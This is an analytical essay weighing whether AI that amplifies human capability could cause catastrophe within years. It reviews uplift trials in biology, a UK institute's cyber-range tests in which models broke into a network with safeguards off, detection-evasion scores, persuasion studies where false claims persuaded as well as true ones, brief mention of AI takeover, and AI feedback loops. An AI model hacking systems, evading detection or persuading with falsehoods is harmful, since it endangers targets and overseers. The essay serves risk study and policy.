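# Whether AI that amplifies human action could cause catastrophe within a few years

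## The claim, its premises and its terms

Some researchers and company leaders argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe within a few years by making people more capable, even if the AI itself works as intended. They argue that people will use AI to do more, that some of what they do will be dangerous, and that governments, markets and defenders will not be able to adjust in time. Amplification is the increase in what a person or group can do, or in how fast and cheaply they can do it, when they use AI. Critics reply that new technologies spread slowly, that defenders get the same tools as attackers, and that people will decide the outcome.

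In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the interval between a change in technology and the changes in laws and customs that it requires. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machinery maimed American workers for decades before the states replaced the old rules of employer negligence with workers' compensation. The argument about AI starts from the same lag, and adds that the technology may change much faster than factories did and that a single failure during the lag may be too large to repair afterwards.

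### The argument in five steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. AI greatly multiplies what people can do.
2. It does so within years.
3. Dangerous uses arrive before protective ones.
4. Institutions cannot adapt at that speed.
5. Nobody who could stop the process will.

So catastrophe is a serious possibility.

The conclusion is deliberately weak. Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance, and treated the five as independent, would put the chance of all five at about 17 per cent. That is far from a prediction of catastrophe, but it is a risk few people would accept. The premises are also related. The faster AI multiplies abilities, the more likely institutions are to fall behind, so the chance of all five is probably higher than 17 per cent.

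Even if all five premises were true, catastrophe would not necessarily follow. Somebody would also have to want the harm or be willing to risk it, and the premises don't establish that anyone would. The last step is also incomplete, because it concerns only stopping AI development. A society that let development continue could still screen orders for synthetic DNA or repair the software in its hospitals. The conclusion therefore also requires that people fail to steer the technology.

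### Who makes the argument and who answers it

In their March 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse emphasize the speed of change. They expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Governments would then face a series of "grand challenges", including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy and the rights of digital minds. Because people would not speed up along with technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the effect would resemble a century with all its usual inventions in which everyone was awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They do not claim that faster progress is worse overall, and they think preparation can help if it starts early. For instance, agreements to share power may be feasible only before anyone holds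 a decisive advantage.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the broadest version of the case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He compares advanced AI to fifty million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Until now, he argues, the ability to kill on a vast scale and the wish to do so have rarely met in one person. Someone who could make a plague is usually highly trained, with a promising career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill lacks the skill. If these AI geniuses obeyed orders and anyone could rent one, the loner would have that skill available.

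Amodei disclaims "certainty or even likelihood", allows that AI may advance more slowly than he expects, and would bet against a biological attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively, but he is more pessimistic about restraint. He calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because rival companies and authoritarian states would carry on, and he hopes at most that controls on chip exports will give democracies a few more years. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. Amodei runs one of the companies that would have to stop, so he knows the technology well but also has an interest in the premise that nobody can stop it.

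The main reply came earlier, in April 2025, when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades, because capabilities spread slowly from the laboratory into products, habits, organisations and laws, a process called diffusion. They also reject technological determinism, the view that a technology's own development fixes its social effects. They concede that AI capabilities are likely to go on increasing indefinitely and that regulation moves slowly, which they call the "pacing problem". They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large gap for anyone worried about conquest or coups.

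Slow diffusion is only half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. Their 2026 reply to the writer Derek Thompson, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, bases the argument about misuse on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. They concede that AI might upset this balance, and that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids "will be at real risk". Their remedy is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their argument therefore leaves room for dangerous uses to come first in some places, but they deny that defenders must stay behind.

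### When nobody gave the AI its aims

In the amplification argument, humans supply the aims. This differs from loss of control, in which AI systems pursue ends that no human intended and humans cannot stop them. Amodei treats the two dangers separately, and discusses misuse only after asking the reader to suppose that the problem of AI disobedience is solved. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list takeover by AI and takeover by the humans who control it as separate risks.

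The distinction matters because a person can dismiss one danger and still fear the other. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against the intent of its developer or user, as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They are much more concerned about the harm that people and organisations may do by using AI for their own ends, and they describe AI as an "amplifier of existing instabilities".

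The two could happen together. A criminal might use an AI system to break into one company and then find that it had broken into a hundred others. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, describes a slower route, in which AI systems have a better chance of disempowering humans because humans have already given them crucial roles in the economy.

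### Frontier models, agents and open weights

In everyday use, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025, defines it as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA). MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of roughly three each year, so a model could be the most capable of its day and still fall below the legal threshold. The legislature evidently foresaw some of this, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition by the start of 2027 and every year after that.

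An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act as well as answer. Given a goal, it can search the web, write and run code, look at the result and choose the next step without waiting for instructions. Amplification can have larger consequences with agents because one person can direct many of them. The geniuses in Amodei's essay are agents, millions of copies of one model that work for hours or weeks at ten to a hundred times human speed.

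A model's weights are the numerical parameters, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls, so it can refuse requests or close accounts. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and no one can take back the copies. Kapoor and Narayanan say that open-weight models are only months behind the most capable closed ones. If that is right, one company's decision to withhold a dangerous capability delays its wider availability by only months, which makes it easier to believe the premise that nobody will stop the process.

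### How much harm makes a catastrophe

Catastrophe covers mass death, the collapse of essential systems and the lasting loss of self-government, but people set the threshold at very different levels. California's SB 53 sets it at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Amodei writes of a biological attack with "casualties potentially in the millions or more". 80,000 Hours goes further and discusses existential risks, which could end in human extinction or an equally permanent disempowerment of humanity.

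The argument is much easier to defend at California's threshold, because small groups have exceeded that level of harm without AI. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that computer worms have caused billions of dollars in damage. AI would only have to make such events somewhat easier or more frequent, and one lapse in defence would be enough to reach the threshold.

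Killing millions of people would probably take a contagious disease, a major war or a long failure of the systems that supply food and power, and the response would have to fail for weeks or months. History is a weaker guide to harm on this scale. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, one of Amodei's examples, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. Neither it nor the other attackers he lists used a contagious agent, which he attributes to their lack of ability. A costly cyberattack is therefore good evidence for the claim if catastrophe means a billion dollars in damage, but poor evidence if it means a million deaths.

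California's definition, in SB 53, also covers amplification only in part. It includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is the clearest case of amplification. It excludes information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, which is a sensible test of whether the AI added anything. But it covers cyberattacks only when the AI acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A billion-dollar attack that a person steered throughout, while AI sped up every step, seems to fall outside the definition. The definition also excludes any lawful activity of the federal government, whatever its scale.

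### Which premises each kind of harm depends on

For a small group to release a deadly pathogen, AI must give its members skills they would otherwise lack, and protection must lag behind. The rest of the economy can stay much as it is. 80,000 Hours likewise says that malicious people could use AI to design bioweapons even if it never replaced much human labour. AI progress doesn't have to be explosive either, because a model only has to reach a certain level of skill while DNA suppliers still fill orders without screening them and vaccines still take months to reach people.

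A cyberattack that brings down hospitals or a power grid is a similar case, except that defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The outcome then depends almost entirely on whether attackers can use the AI before defenders do, and on how long that lead lasts.

Seizing power with AI depends less on timing than on who has the technology. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Amodei fears that AI could replace them. He also argues that a country could resist such tools only with AI of comparable power, so the risk depends on the balance between rivals. Speed matters because AI that helps build its successor could let whoever is ahead increase their lead. Courts, legislatures and armies would also have to fail to stop the seizure.

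Finally, the pace of change might break institutions even if no one intends harm. Governments would face hard-to-reverse decisions faster than they could think them through, and both weapons and welcome inventions would add to those decisions. The order in which dangerous and protective uses arrive hardly matters in this version. But it depends on AI transforming research and the economy within years, so evidence of slow diffusion weakens it more than the others. Every version assumes that AI adds a great deal to what people could already do without it.

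## How much AI adds to what people can do

AI can increase what a person can do in four ways, and someone planning a fraud could use all of them. It can supply expert skill, so a swindler who cannot program can still make a convincing copy of a bank's website. It can do the work of extra people, writing to ten thousand targets instead of fifty. It can cut the time each step takes from days to minutes. And many AI agents can divide a large job among themselves and pass results along, which used to take an organisation.

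These gains can come separately. A beginner may get real skill from AI but still work slowly and alone, and an expert may get ten times as much done with AI without learning anything from it. Researchers have measured skill and speed fairly well, but they know less about coordination. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of groups of AI agents that do science, takes almost all its controlled results from models older than those used in most of the work it covers.

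### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is amplification as measured in a study that compares people who have AI with people who don't. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that has AI or to a control group that has ordinary tools, usually a web browser with AI sites blocked. Both groups attempt the same task. Random assignment spreads talent and motivation about evenly, so if the AI group does better by more than chance would explain, AI is the likely reason. The control group is essential in studies of dangerous knowledge, because a lot of that knowledge is already in textbooks. Even if the AI's answers look expert, the AI added nothing if people with only a browser did just as well.

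A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model attempts by itself. A high score means the model can produce right answers when a researcher asks in the right way. Benchmarks don't measure whether a beginner would think to ask, would notice a wrong answer or could carry out a right one by hand. They also don't measure what the beginner could have done with a search engine. But when a user can hand a job over entirely to an AI agent, the user's skill hardly matters, and the model's score is a good guide to what the user gains.

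Trials are slow and expensive, especially when the subject is weapons. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, researchers invited more than 7,000 people, vetted the about 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 usable test teams. Participants also know whether they have AI, which may affect how hard they try. In the trial reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), all five participants were co-authors of the paper.

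Because so many people now work with AI, researchers sometimes compare a newer model with an older one instead of with no AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave participants eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. METR randomly assigned each person to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Opus 4.6 presumably helped too, so the gain over working without AI was probably larger.

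### Breaking into a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and has AI models try to break into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. Eight months later, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes how two OpenAI models broke into the hardest range it had built.

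The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, the network had no deliberately planted weak point. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all twelve attempts (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all eleven runs it finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

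No human hackers took part, so this was not an uplift trial. But a person can delegate an entire cyberattack to an AI, so somebody with no hacking skill who could get GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards would have roughly the abilities the institute measured. They could also run as many attempts at once as they could pay for. At the median price, a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000.

The conditions favoured the attacker, however. The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such requests. No security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The missing security team may matter a great deal, because without one the test did not measure the ability to avoid detection, at which the new generation had hardly improved. The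 security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every task in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored only 52 per cent at avoiding detection, against the older model's 51.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, although it judged the model a meaningful risk to real systems. Zero Energy had strong security controls too, so the results may differ because Irregular's targets were tougher or because the institute's tests included a head start. Either way, twelve successes out of twelve leave little doubt that the model can break into a reasonably well-built network that nobody is guarding.

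### Novices in the laboratory

Biology is a harder test of amplification, because the person has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in an equipped laboratory over 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions.

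Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core of the work, as did five of the 76 without it. AI may still have helped a little. Its users did better on four of the five tasks, and 69 per cent of them kept cells growing, against 55 per cent of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The trial could rule out a very large benefit, but too few people finished to distinguish a modest one from none.

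Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice from the models was one cause of the result. They went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI, and found that the models had often given bad advice on choosing materials, a step done on a computer rather than by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use materials and a method that could have worked. Another possible explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by practice. If that were the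 explanation, better models would not change much.

Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) then succeeded at the bench. The rate would have been 21 per cent if all 56 had really chosen correctly. The higher figure is high for novices and suggests that hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. It may somewhat overstate novices' skill, since the people who chose correctly could also have been the more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

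AI has already helped novices much more on work that needs only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people without relevant training to solve problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had attempted four of the eight sets of tasks without AI, and the novices with AI outperformed them on three. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

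*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such studies, likewise concludes that the uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That was a fair conclusion about models from 2025. The failed trial is now only weakly reassuring, because bad advice caused part of the failure and the advice has since improved.

### Changing people's minds

AI's advantage in persuasion comes mainly from speed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.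 The debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best persuader stood to win £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did.

The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. In a second experiment, the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, and its lead disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed one. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. The AI therefore won by saying a lot in a short time and did not need special rhetorical skill.

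The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The shift that AI had produced had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' shift had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

The experimental conditions were also unusually favorable to a persuader. Everyone had chosen to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely pay such close attention outside a paid survey. A lasting change in public opinion would probably take repeated conversations, which are even harder to arrange. A campaign might not need repeated conversations if it could get undecided voters to talk to its AI in the last week before a close election, because the effect would not have time to fade before the vote.

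### Choosing and running experiments

AI also helps with research, including research on AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, one part of what scientists call research taste. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the result and designs the next one. Every model uses the same coding agent, so the models' own programming ability doesn't affect the score. A model scores higher the less computing it needs to match a human expert, and halving the computing needed doubles the score.

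Jaffe and Sherburn found that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on eight open-ended problems of the sort that AI companies work on, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency estimate is rough because the study included so few problems and only 24 experts, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. They also found that the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

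However, they found no such acceleration in the quality of the final results, which kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be real because progress on a research problem usually slows as the easy improvements run out, so a model that ends up only slightly ahead of the experts may have passed their level very early. The faster trend measures how much computing AI saves, while the slower one measures how much better the results are.

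*TasteVal* also takes the research problem as given. Models are weaker at deciding which problems are worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance and about 77 per cent for another researcher. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test in which an agent had six days and the same starting point as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent completed a great deal of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers.

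This weakness in choosing questions limits how far AI can replace scientists, but it matters less for amplification, where the argument assumes that people supply the aims. Somebody who already knows what they want to build does not need AI to choose good questions, and models are strongest once the question is fixed. In mathematics, where the open problems are already written down, Hall and Myers observe that AI is solving extremely hard ones "at a remarkable clip".

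### A prediction from 2025, tested

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events (particularly when the people work in teams) or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They reasoned that chance plays such a large part in these tasks that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance.

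Metaculus, a forecasting website, has regularly compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

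Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August 2026, with the summer contest still under way. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close.

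Those standings show that an AI can get ahead of every human in an open contest, at least partway through. They do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because whoever leads a large field has usually been lucky as well as good, and the leading bot was not competing against a team. The match with the professionals is much closer to what they had in mind. It was a tie, so their prediction still stands, but the comfortable gap that existed when they made it has gone. If they are right about the role of chance, the scores should stay level from now on. If AI is instead in the process of overtaking the professionals, the bots should pull ahead within a few seasons.

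Wilson also reports that the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points per question. Adding AI workers therefore does not improve judgement if the added ones are worse.

The evidence on persuasion counts more strongly against the prediction. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

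If self-interest means money, the donation experiment refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction for small sums, because donors ended up with less money and AI outperformed trained people at persuading them to give. But donors gave at most a pound to a respected charity, and many were presumably glad to. The canvassers also had to type rather than talk. The cases that matter for safety are more like an employee who gives a stranger the company's passwords, or a pensioner who sends their savings to a swindler. The experiment makes those cases somewhat easier to believe, but it did not test them. The debating results don't count against the prediction at all, because changing one's mind about a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice.

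### What a laboratory measure leaves out

Trial participants do what researchers ask, so a trial can estimate how many beginners could complete a dangerous procedure but not how many would want to. If almost nobody wants to, even a large increase in what beginners can do would lead to few attacks. But AI could also increase the number of people who try, because some who would never spend years learning to do harm might try it if it took a weekend. No trial has measured how many such people there are.

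The researchers also provide materials or access. The novices in the study by Hong and colleagues worked in a stocked laboratory, and GPT-6.2 Astra started with a foothold in the network it attacked. Outside these studies, a person has to buy or steal these things, often from suppliers who may ask questions. Someone who completes the procedure still faces further obstacles to causing mass harm.

The tests also mostly lack opponents. The AI Security Institute notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its cyber ranges have lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms. In the persuasion experiments, nobody argued for the other side. Two rival campaigns with equally good AI might cancel each other out, and a company that used AI to look for intruders might catch an attacker who would have gone unnoticed on an unmonitored network.

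Trial results can overstate or understate the chance of a catastrophe. Participants in the biology trial could attempt each task as often as time allowed, while a real attacker might be arrested after the first failure. But trials measure average success rates, and a catastrophe may need only one success. If each attempt has a one per cent chance of working, ten independent attempts have about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred have about a 63 per cent chance. A hundred attempts at a biological attack would require a hundred people to decide separately to try, whereas one person could pay for a hundred attempts at a cyberattack.

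## Whether a century of technical progress could fit into a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress will probably fit into less than ten years once AI can do the work of human researchers. That would require technology as a whole to advance about ten times as fast as it did over the last century. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate how fast the amount of thinking that goes into research could grow, then use a standard economic model to calculate how much new technology this would produce.

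### How fast research effort could grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by at most 4 per cent a year. They measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much, and estimate that it could grow 25-fold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. By early 2025, a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, and together the two trends allow 25 times as many AI researchers of the same quality each year (10 × 2.5).

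A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400 per cent, or 600 times the human rate. That comparison omits how much AI contributes at the start. If AI did 1 per cent as much research as people do, it would do a quarter as much after a year of 25-fold growth and more than six times as much after two. The model therefore depends on AI reaching parity, where it contributes as much to research as all human researchers together, while the trends still hold. Current AI systems are weak at deciding which problems deserve study, so they have probably not reached parity.

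MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and could come well within one. The decade of rapid progress they forecast would begin soon after parity, not in 2025. They also allow for a lag of a few years before extra research turns into technology.

### From research effort to technology

The economic model is an idea production function, which relates the number of researchers to the pace of progress:

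g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and g is its growth rate. S is total research effort, counted in researchers, and α is a constant that converts effort into progress. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

Economists call the first kind "stepping on toes", because people who work on a subject at the same time often duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast. The second kind is called "fishing out", because researchers find the easy ideas first and the remaining ones take more work. With β at 2.4, each doubling in the level of technology makes further progress about five times as hard. If research effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of research effort, so 4 per cent annual growth in researchers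 leads to 1.25 per cent annual growth in technology.

A century of 1.25 per cent annual growth multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. For that to happen in ten years, progress has to become ten times faster and stay that fast. The initial jump takes 21.5 times as much research effort, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year because new ideas become harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold, or an average of 1.9-fold a year. Because research effort would in reality build up gradually, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the requirement at about a doubling every year, which is a thousandfold over ten years.

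MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case fits well over a century of progress into a decade. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that, each year, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running models doubles. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or nearly ten million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress. (Solving their equation continuously gives about 280 years.) They later describe the conservative case as a ten billion-fold increase, but that must be a slip, since both their table and the fivefold rate give ten million.

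If AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, total research effort would still grow far faster than before, as they also point out, but not fast enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. Growth would fall from 2,400 per cent to 24 per cent, and a century in a decade takes about 100 per cent.

### Experiments, equipment and waiting

So far the model assumes that research consists only of thinking. Chemists also need laboratories, and drug developers have to wait while patients take the drug. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring AI research effort to grow 10,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

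| Growth per year | Increase over ten years | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | 1.5-fold | Human researchers today |
| 1.9 times | 600-fold | A century in a decade, if effort jumps at the start |
| 2 times | 1,000-fold | The same, if effort builds up gradually |
| 2.5 times | 10,000-fold | The same, with the allowance for physical bottlenecks |
| 5 times | 10 million-fold | The conservative case |
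| 25 times | 100 trillion-fold | The trend of early 2025, continued for a decade |

The conservative case still exceeds the requirement a thousandfold, but growing 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold would eliminate that margin over ten years.

The allowance comes from a calculation in one of the paper's notes. MacAskill and Moorhouse divide research into thinking (C) and physical inputs such as equipment and manual work (P), and combine them as S = C^0.7 × P^0.3. The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of research spending. If the physical inputs stay fixed, thinking has to rise about 19,000-fold for S to rise 1,000-fold. So the allowance should perhaps be twentyfold, which is still small next to ten million.

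Multiplying the two inputs matters much more, because it means that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Suppose instead that the steps of a research project have to be done in sequence, with 70 per cent of the time spent on thinking and 30 per cent on running experiments. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the experiments would still take as long as before. The project would finish 3.3 times as fast, and adding more AI researchers could not speed it up further.

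Economists use the term "weak link" for a step that limits a whole process. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the same point about whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

If thinking can replace equipment, the conservative case gives about 170 years of progress in ten, even with hardly any growth in equipment. If the steps must happen in sequence, the same equation with the same 70–30 split gives about 20 years. No laboratory has ever had a million thinkers for every machine, so nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

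A related problem is that some experiments can't run side by side, because the design of each depends on the result of the last. In another note, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version of the model in which every doubling of researchers adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress. A ten-million-fold increase in researchers then raises annual growth from 1.5 per cent to 19.6 per cent, about 13 times the normal rate. But growth would reach that level only at the end of the decade, so the average would be about seven times the normal rate, or 70 years of progress. This version also leaves out the effect of fishing out. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on these assumptions their case "no longer seems clear".

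MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. One of their several reasons is that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance enough to make up for medicine and high-energy physics even if those stood still. This argument works if the fields are independent, but they often depend on each other. American farming became so productive that it shrank to less than 1 per cent of the economy, so even a very large improvement in farming would now add little to the economy. Similarly, a thousand years of progress in mathematics might do little for a country short of electricity.

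They also expect AI to get much more out of each experiment by spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and analysing the best ones. I find this their best-supported reply, because in the *TasteVal* study Opus 5.5 matched human experts' results with less than half the computing. But the study found no acceleration in the quality of the final results, so the savings from choosing experiments well are probably limited.

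The shortage of equipment might also be temporary. If thinking became almost free, investors would have a strong reason to pay for more laboratories, and robots could eventually staff them. This reply challenges the weak-link model directly, because the physical inputs would no longer be fixed. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that high-tech factories and power plants usually take one to three years to build, and that people would have to build the first capable robots. The expansion could easily take several years of the decade. Finally, they reply that AI researchers could be far better than people, with expert knowledge of many fields at once. That would help wherever good ideas are scarce, but new drugs would still have to go through trials, however good the ideas behind them.

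A tenfold acceleration of all technology is therefore possible but far from established. The case is much stronger for fields whose experiments run on computers. The danger from amplification depends more on which fields speed up than on the average rate of progress. Someone planning a cyberattack needs only software, while a new vaccine has to go through trials in people.

### When AI improves AI

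AI research runs on computers and might speed itself up. In a software feedback loop, AI improves the algorithms used to build AI, without needing more hardware. Research effort could then keep growing quickly even after companies ran short of chips or electricity.

Most inventions that help researchers don't start a lasting feedback loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier. It saved trips to the library for researchers, including those designing the next photocopier at Xerox, but the effect on photocopiers died out almost immediately. An AI feedback loop can sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, over many doublings.

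The condition follows from the fact that software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. Suppose that every doubling of accumulated research effort makes the software 2.3 times as efficient. The number of AI researchers then grows faster than the amount of research needed for the next doubling of effort, so each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, each doubling takes about 18 per cent longer than the one before and the loop slows down.

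MacAskill and Moorhouse report that past software progress has generally met the condition for an accelerating loop, and they put the chance of such a loop at about even. They see plenty of room for improvement, since by one rough measure learning takes a language model 100,000 times as much computation as it takes a person.

But past researchers also had more computing power every year, so some of the progress attributed to them in the estimates may have come from running more experiments. In a loop on fixed hardware, only the thinking doubles. If the inputs multiply, with the same 70–30 split as before, doubling the thinking would increase total research effort by a factor of only 1.6. A loop that would have made the software 2.3 times as efficient would then make it only 1.8 times as efficient, and the loop would fizzle out.

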